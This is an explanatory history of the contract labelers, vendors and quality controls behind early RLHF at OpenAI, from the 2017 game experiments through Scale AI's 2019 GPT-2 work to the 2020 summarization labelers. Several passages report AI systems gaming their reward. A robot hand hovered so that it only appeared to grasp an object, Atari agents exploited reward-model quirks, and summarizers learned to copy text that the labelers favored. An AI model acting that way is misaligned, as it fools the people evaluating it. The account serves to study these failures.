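# The contract labelers and vendors behind early RLHF on language models

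## What RLHF needs from paid labelers, and how the 2017 experiments got it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its output. A person looks at two things the system has produced and picks the better one. Given enough of these picks, a second network can learn to predict which output people will prefer, and the system then trains to produce output that this network scores highly. Language models are networks that learn to continue text by processing a great deal of it. RLHF matters mostly because it helped turn them into assistants, such as ChatGPT, that answer questions and follow instructions.

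RLHF needs people to judge which of a model's outputs is better. Each judgment is called a preference comparison, and the people who make them are called labelers. Between 2017 and 2022 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, found contractors for this work through Upwork (a site for hiring freelancers), Scale AI (a company that sells labeled data) and a few other suppliers. Research papers tend to describe the labelers in an appendix, although the method doesn't work without them. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) still describes data collection as a critical bottleneck.

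### The loop

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program called the agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to get more of it. This works well in a video game, where the score can serve as the reward, but badly for a robot that should scramble an egg, because nobody knows how to write "well scrambled" as a function of the robot's sensors. Paying a person to watch the robot and hand out the rewards would cost too much, because such agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience.

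In June 2017 a joint team from OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, published a way round the expense. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, put a learned stand-in between the person and the agent. Their loop has three steps:

1. People compare outputs. The agent acts, and a person sees two short samples of its behavior and picks the better one.
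2. A reward model learns from the comparisons. This is a separate network that takes in a piece of behavior and returns a score, and training pushes its scores into line with the picks people made.
3. Reinforcement learning optimizes the model's score. The agent trains against the reward model, which can score millions of moments without tiring, and the new behavior supplies fresh samples to compare.

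The team estimated that using a separate reward model cuts the human feedback an agent needs by about three orders of magnitude. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post that accompanied the paper, describes a simulated one-legged robot that learned to do backflips from about 900 human judgments. Giving them took less than an hour of a person's time, while the agent accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience.

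Labelers cannot make all their judgments at the start, though. When the team collected every comparison early and then let the agent train alone, an agent playing the tennis game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so its volleys went on almost indefinitely. The reward model had not been trained on play like that and overrated it. In a 2018 follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents against them. In several games the predicted reward rose while the real score collapsed. RLHF therefore needs labelers to be available throughout training, before any question of their skill. Gathering labels continuously while the model trains is called online collection, and it makes the experiment depend on the labelers'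 working hours.

### From picks to scores

A pick says only that one thing beat another. To get from picks to scores the 2017 team used a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, a close relative of the Elo ratings that rank chess players. If the reward model gives clip A a total score of r(A) and clip B a total of r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

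$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts that people will choose A with probability e² / (e² + e¹), or about 73%. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeler's actual choice, which is 0.31 if the labeler picked A and 1.31 if the labeler picked B. Over thousands of comparisons, training adjusts the network's scores to make the total penalty small. The prediction depends only on the gap between the scores, so 102 against 101 also gives 73%. The scores therefore have no natural zero or scale, and the team had to normalize them before the agent could use them.

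This formula assumes that people almost never get an easy case wrong. With a gap of 10 points, it puts the chance of someone choosing the worse clip at about 1 in 22,000. Real labelers press the wrong key more often than that, however obvious the answer. The team therefore built in an assumption that 10% of answers are random, which Ibarz and colleagues write as

$$P' = 0.9\,P + 0.05$$

The correction hardly matters in the example above, where it changes 73% to 71%, but it matters more when the scores are far apart. With the 10-point gap, a single typing error would give the uncorrected model a penalty of 10, and training would distort the scores to fit the error. The corrected formula never assigns a choice a probability below 5%, so the penalty for any single answer can't exceed about 3.

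The 10% figure was an assumption about how often paid labelers answer at random, and it held up reasonably well. Half of those random answers would be right by luck, leaving about 5% of all answers wrong even on obvious pairs. In the 2018 follow-up, the contractors' observed mistake rates ranged from 5% to 10%.

### What the contractors did

Christiano and colleagues hired contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. Each contractor read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips. The clips lasted 1 to 2 seconds, and each answer took 3 to 5 seconds on average. The team collected 700 labels for each simulated robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. An experiment with human feedback required between 30 minutes and 5 hours of labeling time, which roughly matches the answer times. At 3 to 5 seconds each, 700 answers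 take 35 to 58 minutes and 5,500 take about 4.5 to 7.5 hours, so the Atari labelers must have averaged close to 3 seconds per answer.

The work required little management, judging by the instructions, which Christiano and colleagues print in full. Contractors signed up for a slot in a spreadsheet, opened a web address at about the appointed time, and found pairs of clips waiting. They were to select the clip "in which better things happen" and ignore how the agent had got into its situation. To work faster, they could use the arrow keys, pressing left or right to choose a clip, up for a tie, and down for "can't tell." A tie counted as half a vote for each clip, and the team discarded the "can't tell" answers. If the server ran out of clips, contractors were to wait a minute and refresh the page, then message "tom" on Slack if that failed (Tom Brown was a co-author).

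Each task also came with a short guide to good and bad behavior. In the single-sentence guide for Cheetah, a running robot, the goal was to move to the right as fast as possible. For Hopper, the robot that later did the backflips, contractors were to judge movement to the right first and use height to break ties. Contractors had to play each Atari game for five minutes before labeling it, because someone new to a game often cannot tell from a short clip what is going on.

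The team chose the shortest clip length that didn't waste labelers' time on orientation. In early trials, cutting clips below a second or two saved labelers almost no time, since most of their effort went into working out what the clip showed. Longer clips took proportionally longer to judge.

The weak point was scheduling, because the team wanted many labels at the start of a run and fewer later, but contractors worked at uneven rates. The Hopper results progress irregularly because one contractor departed from the usual schedule. On two of the eight robot tasks, the researchers ran short of time and an author did the labeling. The authors, not the contractors, also supplied all the feedback for the novel behaviors, including the backflip that both companies put in their announcements. This is slightly at odds with DeepMind's announcement, *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic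 and Legg, 2017), which said that half an hour of feedback from a non-expert was in some cases enough, even for entirely new behaviors.

### Human labels against synthetic ones

Games and simulators compute a true score, which the researchers could hide from the agent and still use themselves. They used it to build a synthetic labeler, a program that always picks whichever of two clips has the higher true score. Comparing agents trained on its labels with agents trained on the contractors' labels shows how much human error and taste reduced the agents' performance.

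On the robot tasks, human labels were between half as useful as synthetic labels and equally useful. On most Atari games, human labels did about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often matched a synthetic set 40% smaller. Christiano and colleagues suggest this may be due to labeling mistakes, different contractors applying different standards within one run, or the uneven pace of labeling, which concentrated labels around a few stages of the agent's development. In Q*bert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing.

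Human feedback sometimes trained agents better than the programmed reward did. Contractors comparing clips of the four-legged Ant robot were told to prefer those in which it stood upright, and the robot learned faster from this feedback than from the true reward. In the driving game Enduro, the score increases only when the player passes another car, but contractors rewarded any progress toward passing one. The resulting agent outperformed one trained on the real score with a comparable algorithm.

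These comparisons are rough because each human result is a single run, while the synthetic results average three or five, and runs of the same experiment can differ a good deal. The follow-up by Ibarz and colleagues gives stronger evidence, and its results are less favorable to human labels. It again used contractors with no background in the field, this time for up to 6,800 labels a game, with a new batch of clips about every six hours. Human labels beat synthetic ones in only one of nine games, did about as well in most, and did clearly worse in three.

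Carelessness explains only part of the shortfall. In Pong and Breakout, the labelers cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent learned to sometimes drop the ball and get an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of exploration, labelers penalized the character's deaths, which the score does not, and the agent became passive. The reward models had learned preferences that the researchers did not intend to teach. Labelers can also misjudge what they see. OpenAI reported that a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead hovered between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help evaluators judge depth.

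### Why text is harder

Almost everything that made the 2017 labor cheap disappears when the output is text.

Labeling text is slow because labelers have to read it. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), OpenAI's first application of the method to a language model, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues had labelers read a news article or a Reddit post of up to 500 tokens (word fragments) and then choose among four summaries of up to 75 tokens each. At the upper limit that comes to around 600 words, which takes an ordinary reader two or three minutes. At two and a half minutes per label, one person would produce 24 labels an hour, compared with the 750 an hour that Ibarz and colleagues estimated for games. Ziegler and colleagues showed four summaries instead of two so that labelers could compare more candidates for each source text they read.

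Text quality also has several dimensions, whereas Cheetah only has to move right. A labeler may have to choose between a summary that is accurate but clumsy and one that is fluent and complete except for one invented detail. Ziegler and colleagues call the evaluation of a summary "both subjective and multidimensional," and they found consistent labeling difficult even for honest labelers, themselves included. A year later, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) gave their labelers six qualities to weigh, from faithfulness to the essence of the post down to style, and told them there were no hard and fast rules for trading one against another. The Bradley-Terry formula doesn't represent these tradeoffs, since it accepts a winner and returns one number. *Lecture 8*, a 2020s teaching text on preference data, describes preferences as "multidimensional,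 squashed into one number," and presents the same formula as the backbone of reward modeling for language models.

The biggest problem may be the lack of an objective score for summaries. In 2017 the researchers could check any contractor against the game score, but a buyer of summary labels can only judge a labeler by asking other people, who disagree among themselves. Quality control then requires separate work, including testing labelers, giving them feedback and firing some of them. Stiennon and colleagues' training set took thousands of labeler hours, compared with at most five for a game.

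### Three kinds of supplier

A laboratory can buy this labor in three forms, all available by 2017. A crowdsourcing platform, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, offers small tasks to anonymous workers at a price per task. On a freelance marketplace, such as Upwork, the client hires and manages named individuals. A managed vendor, such as Scale AI, recruits workers, checks their work, and sells finished labels or staffed teams.

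Projects that used the same vendor could differ in who checked the labelers' work, so a vendor's name in a paper does not show who managed them. In 2019 OpenAI's software sent Scale a text with four candidate continuations and got back a number from 0 to 3. Scale tested the workers and removed poor ones out of OpenAI's sight. Stiennon and colleagues recruited through Upwork and two labeling services, Scale and Lionbridge, but trained and monitored the labelers themselves and built their own website for the work.

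### The question of timing

By the end of 2017, the technical components of RLHF seemed to be in place, though ChatGPT did not appear until November 2022. The formula was 65 years old, and several groups had already trained agents on human preferences in simpler settings. OpenAI's *Gathering human feedback* (2017) released a reward model, a sample agent and the web page for collecting comparisons, in under 1,000 lines of code excluding the agents.

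When did RLHF on language become practical, and why then? "Practical" here means that a lab can run the method repeatedly, at tolerable cost, with labels good enough to improve the model.

Labels have to be collected repeatedly because comparisons of an old model's output lose value as the model changes. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook current to 2026, describes vendors delivering labels in weekly batches so that a lab can collect them on its latest models. What counts as a tolerable cost depends on the buyer. Lambert treats a contract of about $500,000 as small, and notes that many new teams skip human labels and use judgments from other AI models. The 2017 experiments arguably passed all three tests for games. Leike and colleagues thought that the number of comparisons would have to come down for real-world problems, but it rose to about 60,000 for each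 of the first summarization models.

One explanation is that RLHF became practical when labeling markets could supply the judgments it needs. The game experiments offer little support for this, since a spreadsheet and a group of contractors were enough. Text offers more support, because it needs thousands of hours of work from trained people who can read carefully. Lambert reports that even now data vendors are short of supply and book work in high-demand fields weeks ahead. However, this is evidence of scarcity after RLHF succeeded, and the explanation depends on scarcity before then.

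According to the advocacy explanation, RLHF arrived when it did because particular researchers pushed for it. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei co-wrote the 2017 paper and both summarization papers. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano defended his work on the method from 2017 to 2020, partly by discussing whether others would have developed it anyway. A commenter on the post argued that the timing did depend on who did what, because between GPT-3 and ChatGPT no other lab focused on capabilities, except Anthropic, had built its own RLHF pipeline. Another commenter thought the researchers could simply have waited until others did it.

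The model explanation is that language models had to become good enough first. The 2017 reward models were trained from scratch, and the one for the robots had only two layers of 64 units. A reward model for text has to understand language before it can learn from comparisons, so Ziegler and colleagues built theirs from GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Stiennon and colleagues later found that doubling the number of comparisons raised their reward model's accuracy by about 1.1%, while doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8%. The two doublings cost different amounts, so these figures don't show which gave more accuracy for the money.

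All three explanations could be partly true, but they imply different outcomes if someone had given every AI lab 60,000 careful comparisons of summaries in 2017. If the market explanation is right, RLHF on language should have taken off soon afterward. If the model explanation is right, the labels would have gone unused until language models improved. If the advocacy explanation is right, most labs would have ignored the labels.

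## 2019: Scale AI labels GPT-2 outputs within thirty minutes

In 2019 OpenAI ran its first RLHF experiments on a language model and bought the labels from Scale AI. Scale usually took days to complete a job, but OpenAI wanted labels in about half an hour because the model would be training while the labelers worked. Scale met that deadline. The summarization models learned to copy sentences out of the source text, and the labelers preferred these copies to human-written summaries, a preference the researchers did not share.

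### The order

Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 on four tasks. In two, the model continued a short book excerpt, either in a happy tone or with vivid physical description. In the other two, it summarized either news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail or posts from Reddit. For each question, a labeler read one text and chose the best of four outputs.

The style tasks needed about 5,000 labels each, while the main summarization models used 60,000 each. Style questions were also much quicker to read, because the excerpt and its four continuations came to at most 160 tokens, or about 120 words, compared with about 600 words for a full-length summary question.

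OpenAI's 2019 post announcing the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences*, puts the typical wait for a label at about 30 minutes. Scale AI's *How to Label 1M Data Points/Week*, published two months later, gives the requirement as under 30 minutes, at roughly 5,000 labels an hour. At that rate 60,000 labels take 12 hours, although Scale describes the loop as running over a few days. If a person reading full-length summaries produces about 24 labels an hour, 5,000 an hour requires around 200 people working at once, more than the sign-up spreadsheet used in 2017 could have handled.

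OpenAI's software paused training whenever the labels ran late. Each run consisted of 2 million episodes, and in each episode the model wrote one output and received a score for it. If the team gathered N₀ labels before training and wanted N in total, then before episode n the software required

$$l(n) = N_0 + (N - N_0)\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{2{,}000{,}000}\right)^2\right)$$

labels. Under this schedule, three quarters of the labels collected during training had to arrive by the halfway point, and the last quarter of the run needed only about 6% of them. The software kept at least 1,000 questions waiting for labelers at any time, which is 12 minutes of work at 5,000 an hour. It trained the reward model once at the start and retrained it 19 times as labels came in.

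Scale AI had to work quickly because, as the 2017 Pong experiment had shown, a reward model needs fresh labels as the model it scores changes. Collecting labels during training seemed to help with summaries. Labelers preferred the model trained this way to one trained on 60,000 labels of the original GPT-2's output, by 64% to 36% on Reddit posts and 65% to 35% on news, though the paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit. Collecting labels during training made no difference on the style tasks, where the splits were 50–50 and 48–52.

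OpenAI bought all the labels on the fast terms, even for experiments that collected everything in advance, because the team had initially believed that online collection would be crucial. The style experiments therefore went without Scale's slower checks, even though they didn't need the labels quickly.

### What OpenAI told the labelers

The written instructions for each task fit in a few lines. For happy continuations, labelers were to consider the moods of the characters and the narrator and the mood implied by events. They were to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, even if it was cheerful. For descriptiveness, they were to count physical details but not details about abstract facts. A good summary was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own, without adding information that wasn't in the text. For news summaries, labelers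 were also to penalize quotations that did not appear word for word in the article.

OpenAI supplemented this with about 100 example comparisons that the authors had labeled themselves, or about 50 according to the paper's account of the style tasks. These examples helped define the task, so the printed instructions don't include everything the labelers learned. For instance, Ziegler and colleagues write that they told labelers to penalize redundancy. The printed instructions don't include this, but the examples may have covered it.

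An earlier version of the task asked labelers to rate outputs from 1 to 10. A good labeler's rating carries more information than a choice, but it was hard to tell whether a labeler was good. Two careful people would use the numbers differently, so the team had to normalize their ratings before comparing them. When most outputs deserved a 7 or an 8, a labeler could get past the filter with a simple strategy. Labelers also adjusted their standards as the model changed, so the scores drifted. Choosing the best of four outputs avoids most of these problems and gives a clear baseline, since someone who guesses will match any given answer a quarter of the time.

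### Why Scale's usual checks didn't fit

On most projects, Scale sent each task to several people, who either answered it independently or reviewed one another's work. This caught errors and let Scale grade each worker against the finished answer. Scale then held the completed batch for a while before delivering it. During that time, it learned more about the workers and could send doubtful tasks out again.

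OpenAI's deadline ruled out both checks. Scale had to return each answer as soon as one person had given it, so nobody could review it first, and Scale could not recall it if the labeler later proved careless. OpenAI collected answers from five different people on 5% of the questions, but used these to measure agreement. Its label counts include the repeats, so 60,000 labels covered only about 50,000 distinct questions.

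### How benchmark tasks worked

Scale already had a method that did not depend on people reviewing each other. A benchmark task is a task with a trusted answer, hidden among ordinary tasks to measure a labeler's quality. Scale's in-house team normally wrote benchmarks by hand, but that would have held up OpenAI's experiments, and with material this subjective the team had difficulty finding questions whose answers were certain. For this order Scale built software that found them automatically. The process went as follows:

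1. Scale taught the task to a small number of labelers it trusted, using OpenAI's instructions.
2. The software took some questions with outputs from the original GPT-2 and sent each one to several of these labelers. If nearly all of them chose the same option, the question became a benchmark task and that option became its correct answer.
3. Once there were enough benchmarks, Scale opened the project to its wider remote workforce.
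4. The software mixed benchmarks in with the real questions and kept a running estimate of each labeler's reliability.
5. When the software suspected that someone's quality had dipped, it gave that person more benchmarks.
6. Scale removed labelers who did badly on them.

Scale added the fifth step after a first version, which served benchmarks at a fixed rate, took too long to evaluate labelers. The rate determines how many real questions a labeler answers before the test ends. In a made-up example, a conscientious labeler gets 80% of benchmarks right and Scale requires 6 out of 10. That labeler passes about 97% of the time, and someone who guesses passes about 2% of the time, so ten benchmarks are enough to tell them apart. The guesser answers 90 real questions before finishing the test if one task in ten is a benchmark, but only about 10 if every second task is.

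Scale wrote that benchmarks let it guarantee that no customer received work from labelers below its quality threshold. But Ziegler and colleagues found that with online data collection, OpenAI might already have trained the reward model on some of a poor worker's answers by the time Scale identified that person. Both accounts can be accurate, since a labeler can be above the threshold when an answer goes out and fall below it an hour later.

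The benchmarks also became outdated as training changed the model. They contained the original GPT-2's writing, as the real questions did at the start of a run, but the real questions later began to look different. An attentive labeler could in principle then have spotted the tests.

The published label counts don't include the labor that went into this checking. Scale discarded the answers to quality-control questions, along with data from labelers it found to be poor. In a short training run, the discarded labels could easily outnumber the ones OpenAI used, though in longer runs they added only modestly to the total. Scale could also spread this work over several tasks by keeping track of consistently good labelers.

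Scale later adopted the benchmark software for all its language and categorization work and for parts of its image labeling. The software's origin complicates the market explanation of RLHF's timing. Scale was labeling millions of items a day when the order came in, but it had no way to check subjective answers within minutes until a research team asked for one. Still, OpenAI could only place the order because a company with thousands of remote workers already existed.

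### "Pick the longest option"

Only questions on which trusted labelers agreed could become benchmarks, so the benchmarks were easier than the real work. Scale knowingly accepted this because it wanted to remove people who were cheating or unable to do the task, while leaving honest labelers free to disagree on hard cases. A test made of easy questions is good at catching people who guess, but much worse at catching people who have found a shortcut that works on easy questions.

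Labelers found a shortcut on the descriptiveness task. The most descriptive of the four continuations was very often also the longest, and a labeler could spot the longest without reading any of them. Someone who always picked the longest did well enough on the benchmarks to stay on the project, and Scale notes that this was far more lucrative than working honestly.

Scale caught the shortcut because an audit found a dip in quality and the average time per task had started to fall. It then added benchmarks in which the longest option was wrong and gave them extra weight, so that labelers using the shortcut would fail. Someone had to identify the shortcut first, because these labelers had been passing the existing benchmarks.

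Alerts also went off when the agreement rate, the number of labels per hour or the time per task left its expected range. Staff reviewed labelers close to the cutoff to see whether the software was removing good labelers or keeping bad ones. Every day, workers relabeled a small sample that OpenAI's researchers had labeled, and Scale received an alert if the quality was too low. Scale also ran copies of old projects to test changes to the system, and at one point used them to keep its workers in practice while they waited for OpenAI to send more questions.

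### How often people agreed

After collecting the data, Ziegler and colleagues took 100 questions that five labelers had answered, for each of two tasks, and two of the authors answered them as well. An appendix to the paper reports how often two people chose the same option out of four:

| Who is compared | Happy continuations | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two random choices | 25% | 25% |
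| Two labelers | 38 ± 2% | 46 ± 2% |
| An author and a labeler | 44 ± 5% | 38 ± 5% |
| Two authors | 62 ± 5% | 61 ± 5% |

These rates come from choices among four options, so they can't be compared directly with rates from choices between two, where guessing alone gives 50%. Even the authors, who had designed the tasks, disagreed with each other on almost four questions in ten, partly because all four options came from the same model and were often similar.

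The paper's main text gives 38% and 46% as the rates at which authors agreed with labelers, but the appendix gives them as the rates at which labelers agreed with each other. The appendix is more likely to be right, because it lists every pairing with its margin of error, and a writer could easily have copied the wrong row into the main text.

If the appendix is correct, labelers judging Reddit summaries agreed with each other more often (46%) than with the authors (38%), as one would expect if the labelers shared a standard that the authors didn't hold. On the happy continuations, labelers agreed with the authors more often than with each other. The evidence is weak either way, since a gap of 8 points is not large when one of the two figures has a margin of 5. If the main text is correct, labelers agreed with the authors on summaries 46% of the time, and this sign of a separate standard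 disappears.

### The models learn to copy

On the style tasks, labelers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original GPT-2's 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for descriptiveness. Training on four times as many labels brought no clear improvement. For happiness, the team also trained a model using scores from a classifier that had learned to recognize positive product reviews, but labelers preferred the model trained on human judgments 77% of the time.

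The summarization model trained on 60,000 labels beat the human-written summaries that came with the data on 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. Three labelers judged each of 1,024 texts, and the majority decided. Ziegler and colleagues found these results worrying, and when they looked at the summaries they saw that the model was mostly copying whole sentences from the source.

The next table gives the share of summary sentences each system copied and how many summaries out of 30 the authors judged accurate. The "imitation" model learned from the human-written summaries without preference comparisons.

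| Source of the summaries | Reddit: copied | Reddit: accurate | News: copied | News: accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 4% | 6 of 30 | 8% | 6 of 30 |
| RLHF, 60,000 labels | 71% | 26 of 30 | 98% | 29 of 30 |
| Imitation | 3% | 8 of 30 | 16% | 19 of 30 |
| Imitation, then RLHF | 6% | 11 of 30 | 30% | 20 of 30 |
| People | 1% | not counted | 3% | not counted |

The RLHF model was somewhat selective in what it copied. It opened with the first three words of the Reddit post 28% of the time, but only 0.2% of the time when the post began with a filler such as "hi" or "okay." The labelers may have had little to do with this, though, because the original GPT-2 also skipped such openings.

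Labelers preferred the first three sentences of the source, presented as a summary, to the RLHF model's summaries on 55% of Reddit posts and 60% of news articles. They also preferred them to the human-written summaries on 97% of Reddit posts and 89% of articles. OpenAI disagreed, writing in its announcement that the human summaries were accurate and captured the overall message better.

The 96% result mostly shows that the model had learned to produce summaries the labelers liked. Ziegler and colleagues call it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same workforce that trained it, since training rewards the model for exploiting quirks in the labeling process. Rohin Shah was more positive in his *Alignment Newsletter* and thought human evaluation significantly more robust than any automated measure. Human judges are probably better than counting shared words, the standard measure for summaries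 at the time. But here the labelers' scores did not reveal the problem, which the researchers noticed by reading the summaries themselves.

### Why the labelers preferred copies

Part of the explanation is that the instructions penalized inaccuracy but not copying. The original GPT-2 got facts wrong in about four out of five summaries, but the sentences it happened to copy were accurate. A careful labeler following the instructions would often have chosen the copy, and training would then have produced more copying. The rule against altered quotations may have further encouraged copying on the news articles, where the model copied most.

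A preference for accuracy explains some of the labelers' choices quite well. On 80% of Reddit posts and 74% of articles, they preferred the copying model to the one that combined imitation with RLHF. The combined model paraphrased more, but badly, and both imitation-trained models often swapped names or ran separate sentences together.

The instruction to penalize errors does not explain why the human summaries lost. Ziegler and colleagues describe those summaries as accurate, and the instruction gave no reason to reject an accurate summary for using new words. They suggest that the labelers were rushing. Checking whether a sentence appears in the post takes a few seconds, while checking a paraphrase requires understanding both texts. OpenAI describes the resulting rule as "if the summary copies, then select it."

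Nobody published timings for the summary tasks, so the evidence that labelers rushed is circumstantial. On the descriptiveness task, however, workers on the same project took a shortcut when it benefited them. The benchmarks may also have failed to catch the copying shortcut, for much the same reason. They consisted of GPT-2 outputs on which trusted labelers agreed, and when three summaries contain invented facts and the fourth is copied from the post, people will tend to agree on the fourth. A labeler who only looked for copies would have done well on such questions. Scale corrected for length after noticing it, but Ziegler and colleagues say that they failed to detect and penalize the preference for copying, and that online collection had made quality control harder.

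The labelers may also have been partly right, a possibility the 2019 paper doesn't discuss. The following year, Stiennon and colleagues trained their labelers closely and paid them by the hour, and these labelers still preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the human-written summary. When the researchers checked the ratings themselves, they generally agreed. News stories tend to put the main points at the top, and the human summaries in this dataset were originally bullet points, which can read awkwardly as prose.

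On Reddit posts, however, simple copying did poorly in the 2020 study, whereas Scale's labelers had preferred the opening sentences almost every time. Haste or poor instruction is therefore a more convincing explanation for the Reddit result than for the news result. The comparison is imperfect because Stiennon and colleagues had filtered the Reddit data for quality and summary length, so their human summaries were probably better.

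### The overnight bug

One run went wrong in a way that the labelers could see and the researchers could not. It happened during work on the happy continuations, and it came from an error in the reward formula. The model's reward for an output y to a text x was

$$R = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)}$$

Here r is the reward model's score. The second term penalizes drift away from normal English. It compares the output's probability under the model in training, π, with its probability under the original model, ρ, and β sets the penalty's weight. Without the penalty, the model learns to produce nonsense that happens to score well.

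While reorganizing the code, somebody on the team introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. Usually this would do little harm, because reversing the whole formula also rewards the model for drifting away from English, and the output turns to gibberish that anyone would recognize as a fault. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, and the two reversals canceled out for that term. What remained was

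$$R = -r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)}$$

which trains a model to write fluent English that people will dislike as much as possible. OpenAI had told labelers to mark sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the excerpt it was continuing.

Jai and Writer's *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd* (2024), the script of an educational video, explains why the labelers' efforts made things worse. Each time they rated an explicit passage poorly, the reward model got better at recognizing such passages, and the reversed sign meant that GPT-2 was rewarded for writing them. The script attributes the bug to a deleted minus sign, but this is a guess, since OpenAI never published the details.

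The researchers were asleep and found out when the run had finished. The labelers could not stop it. They sent their answers to OpenAI as numbers, with no option for reporting a problem with the experiment. In 2017, contractors with a problem could message one of the researchers on Slack. Ziegler and colleagues suggest borrowing Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker on an assembly line halt production.

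### From online to batched collection

Ziegler and colleagues concluded that data quality was the limiting factor in their experiments and that online collection had made it worse. They did not test this by repeating a run with better labels, but their results suggest that more labels of the same kind would not have helped much. On Reddit posts, labelers preferred the model trained on 60,000 labels to the one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time. On news, they slightly preferred a model trained on 15,000. Results varied considerably between runs, so these comparisons are noisy, but they don't suggest that the team was short of labels. Scale could supply as many as OpenAI wanted, but OpenAI needed labels that its own researchers agreed with.

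Online collection had also made the engineering harder. Labeling, reward-model training and reinforcement learning all ran at the same time, so a bug in one broke the others. To find the bug, the team often had to switch to working offline and then back. Scale put significant work into adapting its quality checks, but label quality still slipped during long runs, and often nobody noticed until the run was over or well after.

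To make the questions clearer, which slower collection would not do, Ziegler and colleagues proposed asking labelers to describe what was wrong with a summary or to correct it. Two people who disagree about a summary's worst fault may still agree that each has found a real one, so careless work would be easier to spot.

They planned to address the timing problem with batched collection. The team would gather a large set of labels on the original model's output, train a reward model on them, and keep that reward model fixed while the language model trained. Labelers would then judge a batch of the new model's output, and the cycle would repeat. Since no training run would depend on immediate answers, each batch could take much longer, leaving time for several people to check the same question and for a vendor to hold back doubtful work. Stiennon and colleagues moved entirely to batches the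 next year.

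## 2020: OpenAI hires and trains its own labelers for summaries

In 2020 OpenAI tried summarization again, this time managing the labelers itself, though it still found them through outside companies. It hired about 80 contractors, according to *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the post that announced the results. The post says OpenAI made the change because labelers in the earlier work had often given high ratings to summaries the researchers thought were average, and the models had learned from those ratings.

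Stiennon and colleagues wanted a model that wrote summaries of under 48 tokens that were as good as possible "according to our judgments." They hired labelers because they couldn't make enough comparisons themselves, so a good labeler was one who chose the summary a researcher would have chosen.

The team used Reddit posts that included the writer's own short summary, and kept only those from forums the general public could follow. About two thirds of the 123,169 remaining posts concerned relationships. The models were built like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, with 1.3 billion or 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Labelers now compared two summaries at a time instead of four, and they worked through large batches rather than supplying answers during a training run.

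### Hiring and training

The researchers began by comparing many summaries themselves. They then hired a few labelers to make comparisons too, and discussed the disagreements before drafting instructions for a larger group.

The instructions for Reddit posts opened with a description of the site and a table translating its slang. They listed six qualities of a good summary, roughly in order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. They also included a worked comparison. They told labelers that they would "pick up" through practice and feedback how to trade one quality against another.

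Recruits from Upwork, Scale and Lionbridge went through the same paid training, in which they labeled a shared set of summaries. After some comparisons, OpenAI immediately showed them which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept those who met minimums for speed and agreement with the researchers.

This resembles Scale's benchmark tasks, except that the trusted answers came from the researchers and a recruit who answered wrongly could learn why. The training could therefore include difficult cases that a hidden test has to avoid. *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023) later recommended similar training, with practice questions built around known traps such as wordy or copied summaries, and a requirement of at least ten adequate answers before anyone started the real work.

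### The daily work

OpenAI built its own website for the project. Each labeler had a profile, so the team could send different comparisons to different people. A single comparison went like this:

1. The labeler read the summaries without the post and wrote down what each one seemed to mean. The team called these notes "naive interpretations."
2. The labeler then read the post.
3. The labeler marked a 9-point scale, which ran from confidence that summary A was better to confidence that B was.
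4. If something seemed wrong or needed explaining, the labeler could write a comment.

In the first step, labelers wrote notes on each summary before seeing the post, because the team defined a good summary as one that conveyed the post to somebody who would never read it. A labeler who has just read the post can't judge this well, because they fill gaps in the summary without noticing. Stiennon and colleagues found that the notes brought out ambiguities that labelers might otherwise have missed. The notes also made it harder to judge summaries by looking for copied sentences, as the 2019 team suspected its labelers had done, since labelers had to put each summary into words before they had a source to compare it with.

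Because labelers could use the 9-point scale differently, the team calculated a separate confidence cutoff for each person, above which that person's choices should match the researchers' 80% of the time. It used only labels above these cutoffs to choose between candidate reward models. Training the reward model required only the labeler's choice of the better summary.

OpenAI paid labelers by the hour, not by the comparison, so they earned nothing extra by rushing through with shortcuts such as always picking the longest summary. Hourly pay also encourages people to work slowly, which may be why recruits had to meet a speed requirement.

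Most comparisons went to only one labeler, but 10–20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool. The team used the pool as a crude measure of quality and showed labelers cases where they had disagreed with others. Labelers could ask questions and discuss hard comparisons in a shared chat room. The researchers held office hours and sometimes arranged one-on-one video calls about disagreements. They also occasionally did the task themselves to check each labeler's choices against their own. They fired the weakest performers and kept good labelers for the life of the project.

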